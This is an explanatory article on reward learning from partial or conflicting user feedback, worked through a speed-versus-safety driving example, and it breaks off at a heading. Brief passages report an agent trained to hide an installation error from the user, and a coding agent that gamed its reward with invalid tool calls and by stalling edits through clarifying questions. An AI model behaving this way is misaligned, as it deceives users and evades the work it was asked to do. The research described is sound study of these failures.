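# Learning from partial or conflicting user feedback when preferences trade off

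## How systems learn what a user wants

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers from a person's feedback what that person wants. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal as a formula. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to shape how chatbots behave. The intuition, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The system usually starts by fitting a reward model, a learned function that gives each option a score meant to match the user's preferences. It then adjusts its behaviour to earn high scores, so any error in the reward model carries over into what the system does.

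For example, a driving assistant might plan trips for a single user. Each trip has a speed score and a safety score from 0 to 10, where higher is better. Trip A is slow but very safe (3, 9), trip B is fast but risky (9, 3), and trip C is in between (6, 6). The user takes trip A and says "too slow", then takes trip B and says "too risky". The assistant has to work out which trip to offer next from feedback like this.

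### The forms feedback takes

The simplest form of feedback is a choice between two options. For example, the assistant shows trips A and C, and the user picks C. Some interfaces ask for more detail, such as a rating on a five- or eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Lambert notes that developers still commonly reduce the reply to a binary signal before training. This leaves a pair of options, one chosen and one rejected. The chosen option is not necessarily good, because the user only preferred it to the alternative shown.

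A rating attaches a number to a single option. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback and trained reward models on each. Their ratings ran from 1 to 10, and training minimised the squared difference between the model's score and the rating. If the user rates trip A at 4 and the model's score is 6, the penalty is 2², or 4. Other developers convert ratings into pairs by matching the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one. People seem to find rating easy. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated short segments of an agent's behaviour and put their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also often gave different ratings to segments that earned similar rewards under the environment's built-in measure, which may reflect preferences it leaves out, or inconsistency.

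OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal. The company began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal. Because the ratings came from a great many people, the episode is evidence about how developers weight their signals, but it is little evidence about any one user's trade-offs.

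Users often volunteer remarks such as "too slow" in ordinary language. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts the feedback people write to chatbots into praise and four kinds of complaint. A dissatisfied user may rephrase the request, point out an error, point it out and explain the fix, or ask for something that the answer left out. Because this feedback isn't numerical, a system needs a way to translate it into numbers. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to do this. Its tests include a driving simulator in which a person can nudge the steering wheel near a construction site and say "Stay away from the cones!" One language model identifies which features of the drive the remark concerns. A second proposes how much, and in which direction, to change the importance of each, along with a degree of confidence.

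In a physical correction, a person nudges the system by turning the steering wheel or pushing a robot's arm, and the system compares the path it had planned with the path that resulted. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a variant in which the robot repeats its motion unchanged while the person rearranges the objects around it, for instance by moving a laptop out of the arm's way.

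Writing assistants and coding tools collect a similar signal when users edit their output. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single edit can supply three kinds of training data. The edited text can serve as an example to imitate. It can also be paired with the original draft and marked as the preferred version. Or the system can count the changes and treat the total as a penalty, which is zero if the user left the draft alone. The choice matters because users may improve a draft only partway. An edited email may be better than the draft but still not what the user ideally wanted, and a system that imitates it would copy its remaining faults.

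Some tools record only whether the user accepted a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* explains how the code editor Cursor turns this into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.25, so the model learns to show nothing when p is lower. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes how Cursor's coding agent also learns from rewards based on user responses. The results they track include whether the agent's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Both systems pool data across users.

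Much of the variety in user feedback disappears before training. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) rewrite four kinds of feedback as statements that one behaviour is better than another. A choice already has this form. A correction means that the corrected path is better than the original, and a demonstration means that the path shown is better than the alternatives. An emergency stop means that standing still is better than carrying on.

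### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to get from such statements to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. Write r(C) and r(A) for the scores that the reward model gives to trips C and A. Then

P(user picks C over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(C) − r(A))).

Suppose a partly trained reward model gives C a score of 2 and A a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the user picks C over A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. If the scores were equal, the predicted chance would be 0.5.

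Training compares this prediction with what the user did. The log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the user's actual choice:

loss = −log P(the choice the user made).

If the user picks C, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the user picks A, it is −log 0.27, about 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to lower the loss, so a choice of C slightly widens the gap between C and A, while a choice of A narrows it. The adjustment after a choice of A is nearly three times as large (0.73 against 0.27) because the model had assigned that choice a lower probability. In a chatbot, the reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for each answer, and training repeats this calculation over a large set of pairs.

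This formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Many versions also multiply the difference by a constant that represents how reliably the person picks the option with the higher score. If the constant is zero, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, they almost always pick the higher-scoring option.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the model. Preferences are transitive, so a user who prefers trip C to trip A, and A to a third trip, also prefers C to the third. A single number represents how much the user values each option, the probability of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their numbers, and each comparison is independent of the rest. Real preferences often violate these conditions, according to the guide. A single number can still represent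 the preferences of a user who cares about several things at once, provided that those things combine into one overall level of satisfaction.

### Attributes and trade-offs

An attribute is one respect in which options differ and about which the user cares. Speed and safety are the two attributes of the driving example. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum, a single score made by multiplying each attribute by a fixed weight and adding the results:

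score = (weight on speed × speed) + (weight on safety × safety).

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that every user has a hidden set of weights of this kind. Shao and colleagues remark that the problem would be easy if people could state their weights, for instance 3 for safety, 2 for speed and 1 for comfort. People find that hard, so Shao and colleagues infer the weights from comparisons instead. Ignoring comfort, weights of 3 for safety and 2 for speed give trip A a score of 33, trip C 30 and trip B 27.

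Feedback narrows down which weights are possible. If the user judges trips by a weighted sum and never errs, picking C over A means that three more points of speed are worth at least as much as three points of safety. The weight on speed must therefore be at least as large as the weight on safety, which rules out weights of 2 on speed and 3 on safety. The method of Abi Nader and colleagues adjusts the weights gradually. If the user presses the accelerator during trip A and turns it into a trip marked (4, 8), the physical correction alone raises the weight on speed and lowers the weight on safety, in proportion to the change in each attribute. If the user also says "too slow" and the language model marks only speed as relevant, the weight on safety stays close to where it was.

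The choice between trips depends on the trade-off rate, which is how much of one attribute the user would give up for one more unit of another, starting from a given option. Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* treats this as the essence of choosing between conflicting aims when the outcomes are certain. A weighted sum fixes the rate, so with the weights above, a point of speed is worth two thirds of a point of safety however slow or dangerous the trip already is. Economists, who call the rate the marginal rate of substitution, generally expect it to vary with what a person already has. For example, they would expect someone with plenty of safety and hardly any speed to give up a lot of safety for a little more speed.

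Some comparisons need no trade-off rate. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Trip C dominates a trip marked (5, 5), so nobody who likes both speed and safety would choose the (5, 5) trip. Shao and colleagues give the example of a car made safer with no loss of speed or comfort, which no rational user would refuse. The Pareto front is the set of options that no available option dominates. Trips A, B and C are all on it, because switching from any one to another improves one attribute and worsens the other. Dominance can therefore rule out bad trips, but it cannot settle the choice among these three. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) use speed against safety in driving as an example where a person may decline to choose, and they let the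 person answer that neither trip ranks above the other.

### Two true remarks

The driving assistant's user has an overall ranking. Suppose the user's true satisfaction is speed multiplied by safety, but the assistant does not know this rule.

| Trip | Speed | Safety | True satisfaction | Safety the user would give up per point of speed, at the margin | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 | "too slow" |
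| B | 9 | 3 | 27 | 1/3 | "too risky" |
| C | 6 | 6 | 36 | 1 | none |

The trade-off rates follow from the rule that satisfaction is speed times safety. A small increase in speed adds satisfaction in proportion to the current safety, and a small increase in safety adds it in proportion to the current speed. A point of speed is therefore worth safety ÷ speed points of safety, which is 9 ÷ 3 = 3 at trip A and 3 ÷ 9 = 1/3 at trip B. "At the margin" means that these rates hold for small changes. For a whole extra point of speed at A, the user would give up 2.25 points of safety, because 4 × 6.75 keeps satisfaction at 27.

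Both remarks are true. At A, trading one point of safety for one point of speed gives (4, 8) and raises satisfaction from 27 to 32, so that trip was too slow. At B, the opposite trade gives (8, 4) and the same increase, so that trip was too risky. Further trades from either point lead to C, where satisfaction is 36 and another trade in either direction would lower it to 35. The user did not change their mind or make a mistake between the two trips. The remarks contradict each other as training data only if the assistant treats each one as a general judgment about speed and safety.

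Conflict within one person's preferences, the subject here, differs from disagreement between people, although the two can produce similar data. Shao and colleagues distinguish between objectives that conflict for a single user and differences in how users weigh those objectives. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) addresses differences between users by fitting a separate Bradley-Terry reward model to each user's comparisons. That helps if one passenger enjoys speed and another dreads it, but it doesn't help the driving assistant, because the two remarks it received come from the same user and would go into the same model. Experiments that pool data from many annotators can still show how a reward model responds to conflicting data, but they cannot show that any single annotator felt the conflict.

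## What a choice, remark or correction leaves unsaid

Feedback is partial when it covers only some of the attributes, situations or actions that matter to the user. The remark "too slow" after trip A is about the speed of that trip. It doesn't cover safety, other trips or what the assistant should have done instead. A choice of trip C over trip A reflects both speed and safety, but it covers only two trips and doesn't include the user's reason.

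### Partial feedback and noisy feedback

Feedback is noisy when the same user might answer the same question differently next time, for instance because they were distracted or pressed the wrong button. Repetition helps with noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model it even reveals the strength of a preference, because people make more slips when two options are close. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate an earlier proof that the probabilities of all possible choices fix every option's score, apart from a constant added to all of them. The proof works because each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in scores. If the user picks C over A with probability p, then

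r(C) − r(A) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If the assistant knows how reliably a user picks the better option, it can infer that a user who picks C over A in 73 out of 100 trials values C about 1 point more.

Repeating partial feedback does not supply what it leaves out. If the user said "too slow" after a hundred identical trips, the assistant would still have no information about how much safety they would give up. In a related setting, where users see only part of what a system did, Lang and colleagues prove that several sets of scores can fit equally well even with unlimited comparisons and exact information about what the user saw and believed. If a designer mistakes partial feedback for noise and treats "too slow" as unreliable, the assistant will give less weight to what the user said about speed and still learn nothing about safety.

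### What one choice establishes

People rarely answer the same question many times, so a system usually has to learn from single choices. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the unknown scores a user gives the options. The feasible set contains every way of scoring the options that fits the feedback so far. If the user never errs, a choice between two options adds one inequality, that the chosen option scores at least as high as the other.

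Suppose the driving assistant assumes that the user judges trips by a weighted sum of speed and safety. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so the assistant can set the weight on speed to w and the weight on safety to 1 − w. As the earlier example showed, choosing C over A means that speed counts for at least as much as safety, so w is at least 0.5. It could still be anything from 0.5, if the user cares equally about both, to 1, if the user cares only about speed.

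The assistant may have to act before it knows more. Suppose it must choose between a trip marked (7, 6), which scores 6 + w, and a trip marked (8, 2), which scores 2 + 6w. The second, riskier trip is better only if w is above 0.8. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and act as if it were correct. An assistant that picked 0.9 would take the (8, 2) trip, although nothing the user did favours 0.9 over 0.6.

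Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. If the assistant takes the (8, 2) trip and w is really 0.5, the user gets a score of 5 instead of 6.5, a loss of 1.5. If it takes the (7, 6) trip and w is really 1, the user gets 7 instead of 8, a loss of 1, so (7, 6) is the cautious choice. It is also better for the user in the running example, whose true satisfaction would be 42, compared with 16 for (8, 2). If even the smallest worst-case loss is too large, the assistant needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

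More feedback can shrink the feasible set, because only scores that fit every piece of feedback stay in it. If the user picked (7, 6) over (8, 2), the assistant could rule out weights above 0.8, leaving the range from 0.5 to 0.8. Some choices rule out nothing. If the user picks a trip marked (6, 8) over one marked (5, 3), the chosen trip dominates the other, so every value of w from 0 to 1 fits the choice.

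The inequality also leaves out the user's reason. The user may have picked C over A because C was faster, or because its route avoided a tunnel. If the reason was the tunnel, the choice doesn't show that w is at least 0.5, since the assistant's score has no term for tunnels. The conclusion also assumes that the user judges trips by a weighted sum, but this user's satisfaction is speed times safety.

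### Four readings of silence

Remarks supply some of the missing reasons, but they also raise the question of how to interpret what the user doesn't mention. After the user says "too slow" at trip A, the assistant could interpret their silence about safety in at least four ways.

| Why the user did not mention safety | What follows about safety | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| It does not matter to them | Its weight is close to zero | Offer the fastest trip |
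| It is fine as it is | A score of 9 is high enough | Look for more speed with little loss of safety |
| They did not notice it | Nothing | Tell them how safe the trip was |
| They had no way to mention it | Nothing | Give them a way to comment on it |

An assistant that concludes that safety does not matter will offer trip B, which the user will call "too risky". Concluding that safety is fine as it is would be closer to the truth but ambiguous, because the user could want to keep safety at 9 or could have enough of it to give some up. In the running example, trip A is safer than the user needs, so an assistant that refused to go below 9 might never find trip C.

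Lang and colleagues describe a software agent that tries and fails to install a graphics driver in two separate runs. In one run the user sees the error message, and in the other the agent sends it where the user won't notice it. The user prefers the run that looks clean, so training gives a higher score to hiding errors. More generally, the researchers show that when users judge from partial observations, standard training rewards whatever looks best to them. If the resulting behaviour is worse than the best available, the agent is making the outcome look better than it is, spending effort on making a good impression, or both.

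A user may also notice a problem and have no way to report it. A thumbs-down button doesn't let the user specify a safety concern, and a choice between two trips doesn't let them object to both. Even a free-form remark or a push helps little if the system has no attribute for what the user meant.

### Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses the first interpretation in the table. If someone explains a choice by naming certain features, the method treats the other features as irrelevant to that choice. The name comes from pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words.

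The system shows the user two options and asks which they prefer and which features mattered. It then swaps the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and keeps the user's choice as the label for the new pair. In Peng and colleagues' example, a user compares mushrooms with values (0, 1) and (10, 2), where the first number might be the amount of poison. The user prefers (0, 1) and names only the first feature, so the system adds a training pair in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). Because the system can swap any combination of unmentioned features, k of them yield up to 2ᵏ − 1 new pairs. A user who names one feature out of six could supply 31 extra comparisons with a single answer.

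In the full method, users also say which option is better on each feature, such as which mushroom has the better colour. Training minimises a weighted average of two Bradley-Terry losses, one for whole options and one for single features. Peng and colleagues got the best results when they weighted the two losses equally.

They first tested the method on simulated users who judged mushrooms by six features. It learned accurate scores from fewer comparisons than a system given only choices, and the advantage was largest when a single feature mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task with eight features, where the language model GPT-4 turned descriptions written by real people, such as "american or delta prefered", into lists of relevant features. In a further study, 36 people, split evenly among three question formats, answered 30 questions each. The method again beat plain comparisons,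 and those who described the important features did not take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration than those who only made choices.

These results come from conditions that suit the method. The score in every experiment was a weighted sum, so a feature with zero weight was irrelevant to every comparison. The simulated mushroom users named exactly the features that affected the score. The 36 participants followed scoring rules that Peng and colleagues gave them, rather than expressing their own tastes. The researchers acknowledge that some preferences do not break down into separate features. For example, a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

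The method can go wrong when an attribute the user didn't mention matters. Suppose the user picks a trip marked (6, 8) over one marked (5, 3) and explains, "because it is faster".

| Pair | True satisfaction | Label in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) against (5, 3) | 48 against 15 | (6, 8) wins, as the user chose |
| (6, 3) against (5, 8), after exchanging safety | 18 against 40 | (6, 3) wins, which is false |

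The user's explanation was true. The chosen trip was one point faster, but it was also five points safer, and the user did not bother to mention safety because it favoured the same trip. The original choice put no limit on the weights, since the chosen trip was better on both measures. In the new pair, however, (6, 3) beats (5, 8) under a weighted sum only if the weight on speed is more than five times the weight on safety. One false label therefore makes the assistant treat the user as nearly indifferent to safety.

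Peng and colleagues considered two versions of the exchange. The first treats an unmentioned feature as irrelevant in general and fills in any possible value. The second treats the feature as irrelevant only in this comparison, for the values shown. They chose the second because it is more cautious, but it does not prevent this error, since the false pair uses only values that the user saw. A learner can avoid the error by leaving unlabelled attributes out of the loss, or it can show the user the inference before training on it.

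### Which mistake is safer

A user who knows that a system is learning may choose their words to teach it. If such a user doesn't mention safety, that suggests it doesn't matter to them, because a good teacher would have mentioned it if it did. Other users just react to what bothers them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask which is less harmful when wrong, assuming that a person is teaching or assuming that they aren't. They use "literal" for a person who simply pursues their own goal and "pedagogic" for one who chooses actions that help a robot infer the goal. A robot is literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is learning from.

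In one of their examples, a robot watches a person walk to a destination and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially considers both answers equally likely, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, lowers it to zero, because such a person would have taken the grass if it were allowed. If the person was literal, the pedagogic robot has become certain on weak evidence.

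Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds well beyond the example. Their proof compares the payoffs from three pairings:

1. A literal robot does as well as possible with a literal person, so a pedagogic robot can do no better with that person.
2. A person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as a person who does not.
3. It follows that a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

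The argument requires that the person and the robot have the same payoff, that each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it assumes, and that people's attempts to teach do not confuse a literal robot. Step 2 fails without the last condition. Even when the proof holds, a pedagogic robot does at least as well as a literal one if the person is pedagogic in the way the robot expects.

To test whether the result holds for real people, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment with 60 participants. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned points for what a learner could do after watching them. Milli and Dragan then had simulated robots infer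 the rules from these paths.

As the theory predicted, a pedagogic robot with literal people was significantly less accurate than a literal robot with people who were trying to teach. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot even with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not significant. This was partly because not everyone taught as the model assumed. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the participants who acted only for themselves, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of those who had a learner to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%. That would still have beaten the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

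The experiment used paths through a grid, so it is only indirect evidence about spoken remarks, but the proof covers any feedback that meets its conditions. It suggests that an assistant that hears an unprompted "too slow" should draw a conclusion about speed but not about safety. Peng and colleagues' system, by contrast, asked users directly which features mattered. Leaving a feature out of the answer to such a question is better evidence that it doesn't matter than leaving it out of a complaint, although the example of the two trips shows that even the answer can be incomplete.

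### Corrections that change too much

Physical corrections present a different difficulty. A remark usually concerns one attribute, but a push on a robot's arm may change several at once, and the user may not have intended every change. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, compared two ways of learning from such pushes. The all-at-once rule changes every weight in proportion to how much the push changed that feature:

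new weight = old weight + step size × (feature after the push − feature before it).

The one-at-a-time rule uses the same formula but updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. Suppose the user of the driving assistant presses the accelerator and changes trip A from (3, 9) to (5, 8). With a step size of 1, the all-at-once rule raises the weight on speed by 2 and lowers the weight on safety by 1, while the one-at-a-time rule only raises the weight on speed by 2.

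In a simulation, a robot carried a cup of coffee too high above a table. When the simulated person corrected it perfectly, the two rules gave the same result. Losey and colleagues then made the corrections imprecise, so that the person tended to pull the cup towards their body while pushing it down. This person corrected the all-at-once robot in an average of 5.24 timesteps, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot, because they had to undo what they had accidentally taught it.

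Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm with seven joints as it carried a cup. The researchers first showed them the path the robot should learn, and each person then tried both rules on two tasks. In one task only the cup's height was wrong, and in the other both its height and angle were wrong. With the one-at-a-time rule, the robot learned significantly better weights when both features needed correction. When only the height was wrong, the rule protected the angle, which was already right, but the robot learned the height less accurately. On both tasks the robot made fewer changes in the wrong direction under this rule, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. The time and force they used to make corrections did not differ significantly between the rules.

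A side effect can also be deliberate. The change from (3, 9) to (5, 8) raises the driving user's true satisfaction from 27 to 40, so they may have willingly given up one point of safety for two points of speed. In that case, the one-at-a-time rule discards information about the trade-off. If the loss of safety was accidental, an assistant using the all-at-once rule learns something false. The car moves the same way in both cases, so the assistant cannot tell them apart from the correction alone.

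Both rules assume that the robot already has a feature for whatever the person is trying to correct. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, drop this assumption. Their robot first works out how its known features changed, and then calculates the gentlest push that would have produced the same change. If the actual push was much stronger, the person was probably trying to do something else. For example, suppose a robot knows only about the height of the cup and the person pushes mostly sideways. The push lowers the cup a little, but a light downward push would have done the same, so height is a poor explanation. The robot's confidence in its explanation is

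confidence = constant / (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest equivalent push),

where effort is the square of the force. With a constant of 1, an effort of 10 where 9 would have been enough gives a confidence of 1, and an effort of 10 where 2 would have been enough gives 0.125. The robot converts this figure into a probability that its features explain the push, and it scales down its learning accordingly. If the probability is zero, it learns nothing.

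Bobu and colleagues tried this test with twelve people on four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, its movements ended up significantly closer to the ideal than those of a robot that learned from every push. In the other two, the test made no significant difference. Participants reported less unintended learning with the test. It stops the robot from changing weights unrelated to what the person wanted, but it does not reveal what that was.

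The test can fail when a missing feature happens to vary with a known one. In another part of the research, people guided the arm along a path that kept the cup away from their bodies, a feature the robot did not have. Some of their paths also kept the cup away from a laptop, a feature it did have. From at least one such path, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Similarly, a driving assistant that knows only about speed and safety could mistake a carsick passenger's braking for a preference for safety.

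### Using words to interpret a push

Words can help to separate the intended part of a correction from the rest. The driving system of Abi Nader and colleagues combines the physical correction with the change that its language models suggest on the basis of a remark. For each weight, its update rule amounts to

change in weight = (V × s)/(V + s) × (change in the feature) + V/(V + s) × (change suggested by the words).

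V sets how freely the weight can move. It is large for features that the remark concerns and small for the others. The other quantity, s, measures how uncertain the language model is about its suggestion. The system follows the remark when s is close to zero, but when s is very large, the remark has little effect and the physical correction decides the change.

Suppose the user makes the same correction, from (3, 9) to (5, 8), but adds the remark "too slow". Let V be 1 for speed and 0.01 for safety, let s be 1 for both, and let the language model's suggested change be 1 for the weight on speed and 0 for the weight on safety. The weight on speed rises by 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.5, and the weight on safety falls by only about 0.01. Without the remark, the all-at-once rule would have lowered the weight on safety by 1. Silence about safety therefore leaves the assistant's earlier estimate almost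 unchanged, whereas under Peng and colleagues' method it would count as evidence that safety was irrelevant. However, the assistant also ignores the safety that the user may have knowingly given up.

In a simulated drive past a cone and a puddle, the system's average error in the weights was 0.076, compared with 0.594 when it learned from physical corrections alone. A version that used the words only to select the relevant features had an error of 0.303, about half that of corrections alone. In a simulated robot-arm task, selecting features made almost no difference (0.100 against 0.102), while the full system's error was 0.044. Knowing which attribute the user means can therefore help much less than also estimating how far to move its weight.

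Fifteen people without special expertise then taught the driving system with a real steering wheel and their voices. The combined system learned more accurately than versions that used only physical corrections or only words, and participants ranked it highest. They did not find it significantly easier to use or more predictable than the version without words. Many of their instructions, such as "move to the right lane", did not name any feature the system knew, and it then relied more on the steering. One person told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it.

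In the user studies by Abi Nader, Bobu, Losey, Peng and their colleagues, the researchers set the participants' goals, which let them measure errors against a known answer. The studies therefore provide little evidence about what people leave out when the preferences are their own. A person who is still making up their mind about speed and safety may leave out more.

### Actions that draw no feedback

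Whether feedback is missing sometimes depends on what the system does. If an action never draws criticism, training can favour it for that reason alone. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Its training pools feedback from many users, so the cases show how missing feedback affects training but not how any one user makes trade-offs.

Cursor's model Composer calls tools to do things like read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those calls never received a negative reward. Suppose the model succeeds at a hard task one time in five, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Its average reward is then −0.6, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Training makes failed attempts less likely but doesn't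 discourage invalid calls, so invalid calls become a larger share of what the model does. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to the user's code, so it could not be penalised for code it never wrote. Jackson and colleagues say that nothing in the reward ever reversed this incentive, and that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had left it unchecked. They noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilise the behaviour, though they do not explain how.

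Inaction does not always need a penalty. Cursor's code suggestion tool needs none, because its other rewards make staying silent the higher-scoring choice only when the user is unlikely to accept a suggestion. The right penalty is harder to set for Composer, because users sometimes want a question before an edit. Without a penalty, the model had become more likely to avoid work, but penalizing every question would push it towards careless edits. The driving assistant would have the same problem if it learned only from remarks about completed trips, because it could avoid being called "too slow" or "too risky" by declining every difficult journey.

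## Why partial feedback read as complete contradicts itself

The driving assistant heard two true remarks from one user, "too slow" after trip A and "too risky" after trip B. The argument that such remarks turn into contradictory training data has four premises:

1. The user's satisfaction with an option depends on several attributes.
2. Each piece of feedback reports on only some of them.
3. The learner gives each piece a complete reading, which means treating it as the user's verdict on the whole option.
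4. The reward model gives each option a single score.

The training labels can therefore conflict even though the user's preferences do not. If the assistant reads "too slow" as a complete judgment of trip A, it concludes that A was a bad trip and that a faster one would have been better, so it records that B beats A. If it reads "too risky" as a complete judgment of trip B, it records that A beats B. If each trip gets one score, the scores can't satisfy both records.

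### How far each premise holds

Satisfaction with a drive clearly depends on several attributes, since someone who cared only about speed would not have complained that trip B was too risky.

The argument applies mainly to complaints, instructions and ratings of a single attribute. It also applies when someone in a hurry chooses between two trips by looking only at the travel time. A considered choice between the trips isn't partial in this way, because it already reflects both attributes.

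Most of the harm comes from reading partial feedback as complete, which designers can avoid. A more careful assistant could take "too slow" as a remark about small changes, and record that a slightly faster and slightly less safe trip, (4, 8), beats A. Likewise, it could record that (8, 4) beats B. Both records are true, and a reward model that can give every trip its own score can fit both.

Using a single score does not by itself cause the contradiction, because the user's true satisfaction is a single number for each trip and both remarks came from it. Separate scores for speed and safety would also remove the contradiction, since "too slow" would then affect only the speed score. But the assistant would still need a rate for trading speed against safety to choose a trip.

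The argument also has the unstated premise that the available options trade one attribute against another. If the alternative to both A and B were a trip marked (9, 9), "too slow" and "too risky" would both count in its favour and the labels would agree.

### What training does with the two labels

Let d be the learned gap between the two trips, r(B) − r(A). With one label in each direction, the Bradley-Terry loss is

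loss = log(1 + e^−d) + log(1 + e^d).

The label "B beats A" pushes the score gap d up with a force of 1 − P, where P is the predicted chance that B wins, and the label "A beats B" pushes d down with a force of P. When the scores are equal, P is 0.5 and the two forces cancel. The loss is then 2 log 2, or about 1.39, and any other gap makes it larger (a gap of 1 gives 1.63). A larger model or longer training cannot reduce the loss below this minimum, because the loss depends only on d.

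Trip C appears in neither label, so neither gives the assistant a reason to change C's score. If the reward model is a neural network, that score may change as a side effect of other updates, but nothing pushes it towards the right value. The two complaints together suggest that the user wants something in between, like C, yet the assistant learns nothing about C from them.

Suppose the user complains about slowness three times for every complaint about risk. The forces balance when 3(1 − P) = P, so P is 0.75 and the learned gap is log 3, or about 1.1 in favour of B, although the user values A and B equally, at 27. If these complaints were repeated answers to one question, the gap would measure the strength of the preference, but the ratio may only reflect that the assistant chose trip A three times as often. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance, since one frightening drive can matter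 more to a passenger than three slow ones.

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) observed a similar effect in language models. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. An answer's score depends on how much training has raised its probability. The training data were synthetic dialogues whose mix of opinions matched survey results from particular countries, so the conflict was between many people. During training, the chosen answer's lead in score over the rejected one grew when the chosen answer expressed the most common opinion. When it expressed the least common opinion, it consistently scored below the rejected answer and fell further behind.

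The losses for two opposed objectives are both positive, so they cannot sum to zero. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) overstates the cancellation by describing them as exact opposites. Only the gradients cancel, and with equal weights they do so only when the two options have equal scores. The remaining loss of 2 log 2 is useful to a designer because it shows that the labels disagree.

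### True answers that a weighted sum cannot fit

Labels can also appear to conflict when every one of them is a considered verdict on the whole option. Suppose the assistant asks the user to choose between C and A, and then between C and B. The user truthfully picks C both times. If the assistant uses a weighted sum with a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the scores are

A = 9 − 6w, B = 3 + 6w, C = 6.

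As before, C beats A only if w is above 0.5 and beats B only if w is below 0.5. The loss on the two answers is the earlier one with 6w − 3 in place of d. Training settles at w = 0.5, where all three trips score 6 and the loss is again 2 log 2.

Here it is correct to read the feedback as complete, but the model has the wrong form. Trip C lies halfway between A and B on both attributes, so any weighted sum gives it the average of their scores and cannot rank it above both. No value of w fits the more careful records from earlier either, because (4, 8) beats A only if w is above one half and (8, 4) beats B only if w is below one half.

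A model that multiplies speed by safety fits all of these answers, as does one that gives each trip its own score. As a rough test, if a more flexible model reduces the loss, the old form was too restrictive. No form can fit both "B beats A" and "A beats B". A restrictive form is a problem for methods that assume a weighted sum, such as those of Shao and colleagues and Losey and colleagues, but the reward models behind chatbots are in principle flexible enough to avoid it.

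### Hidden context and the Borda count

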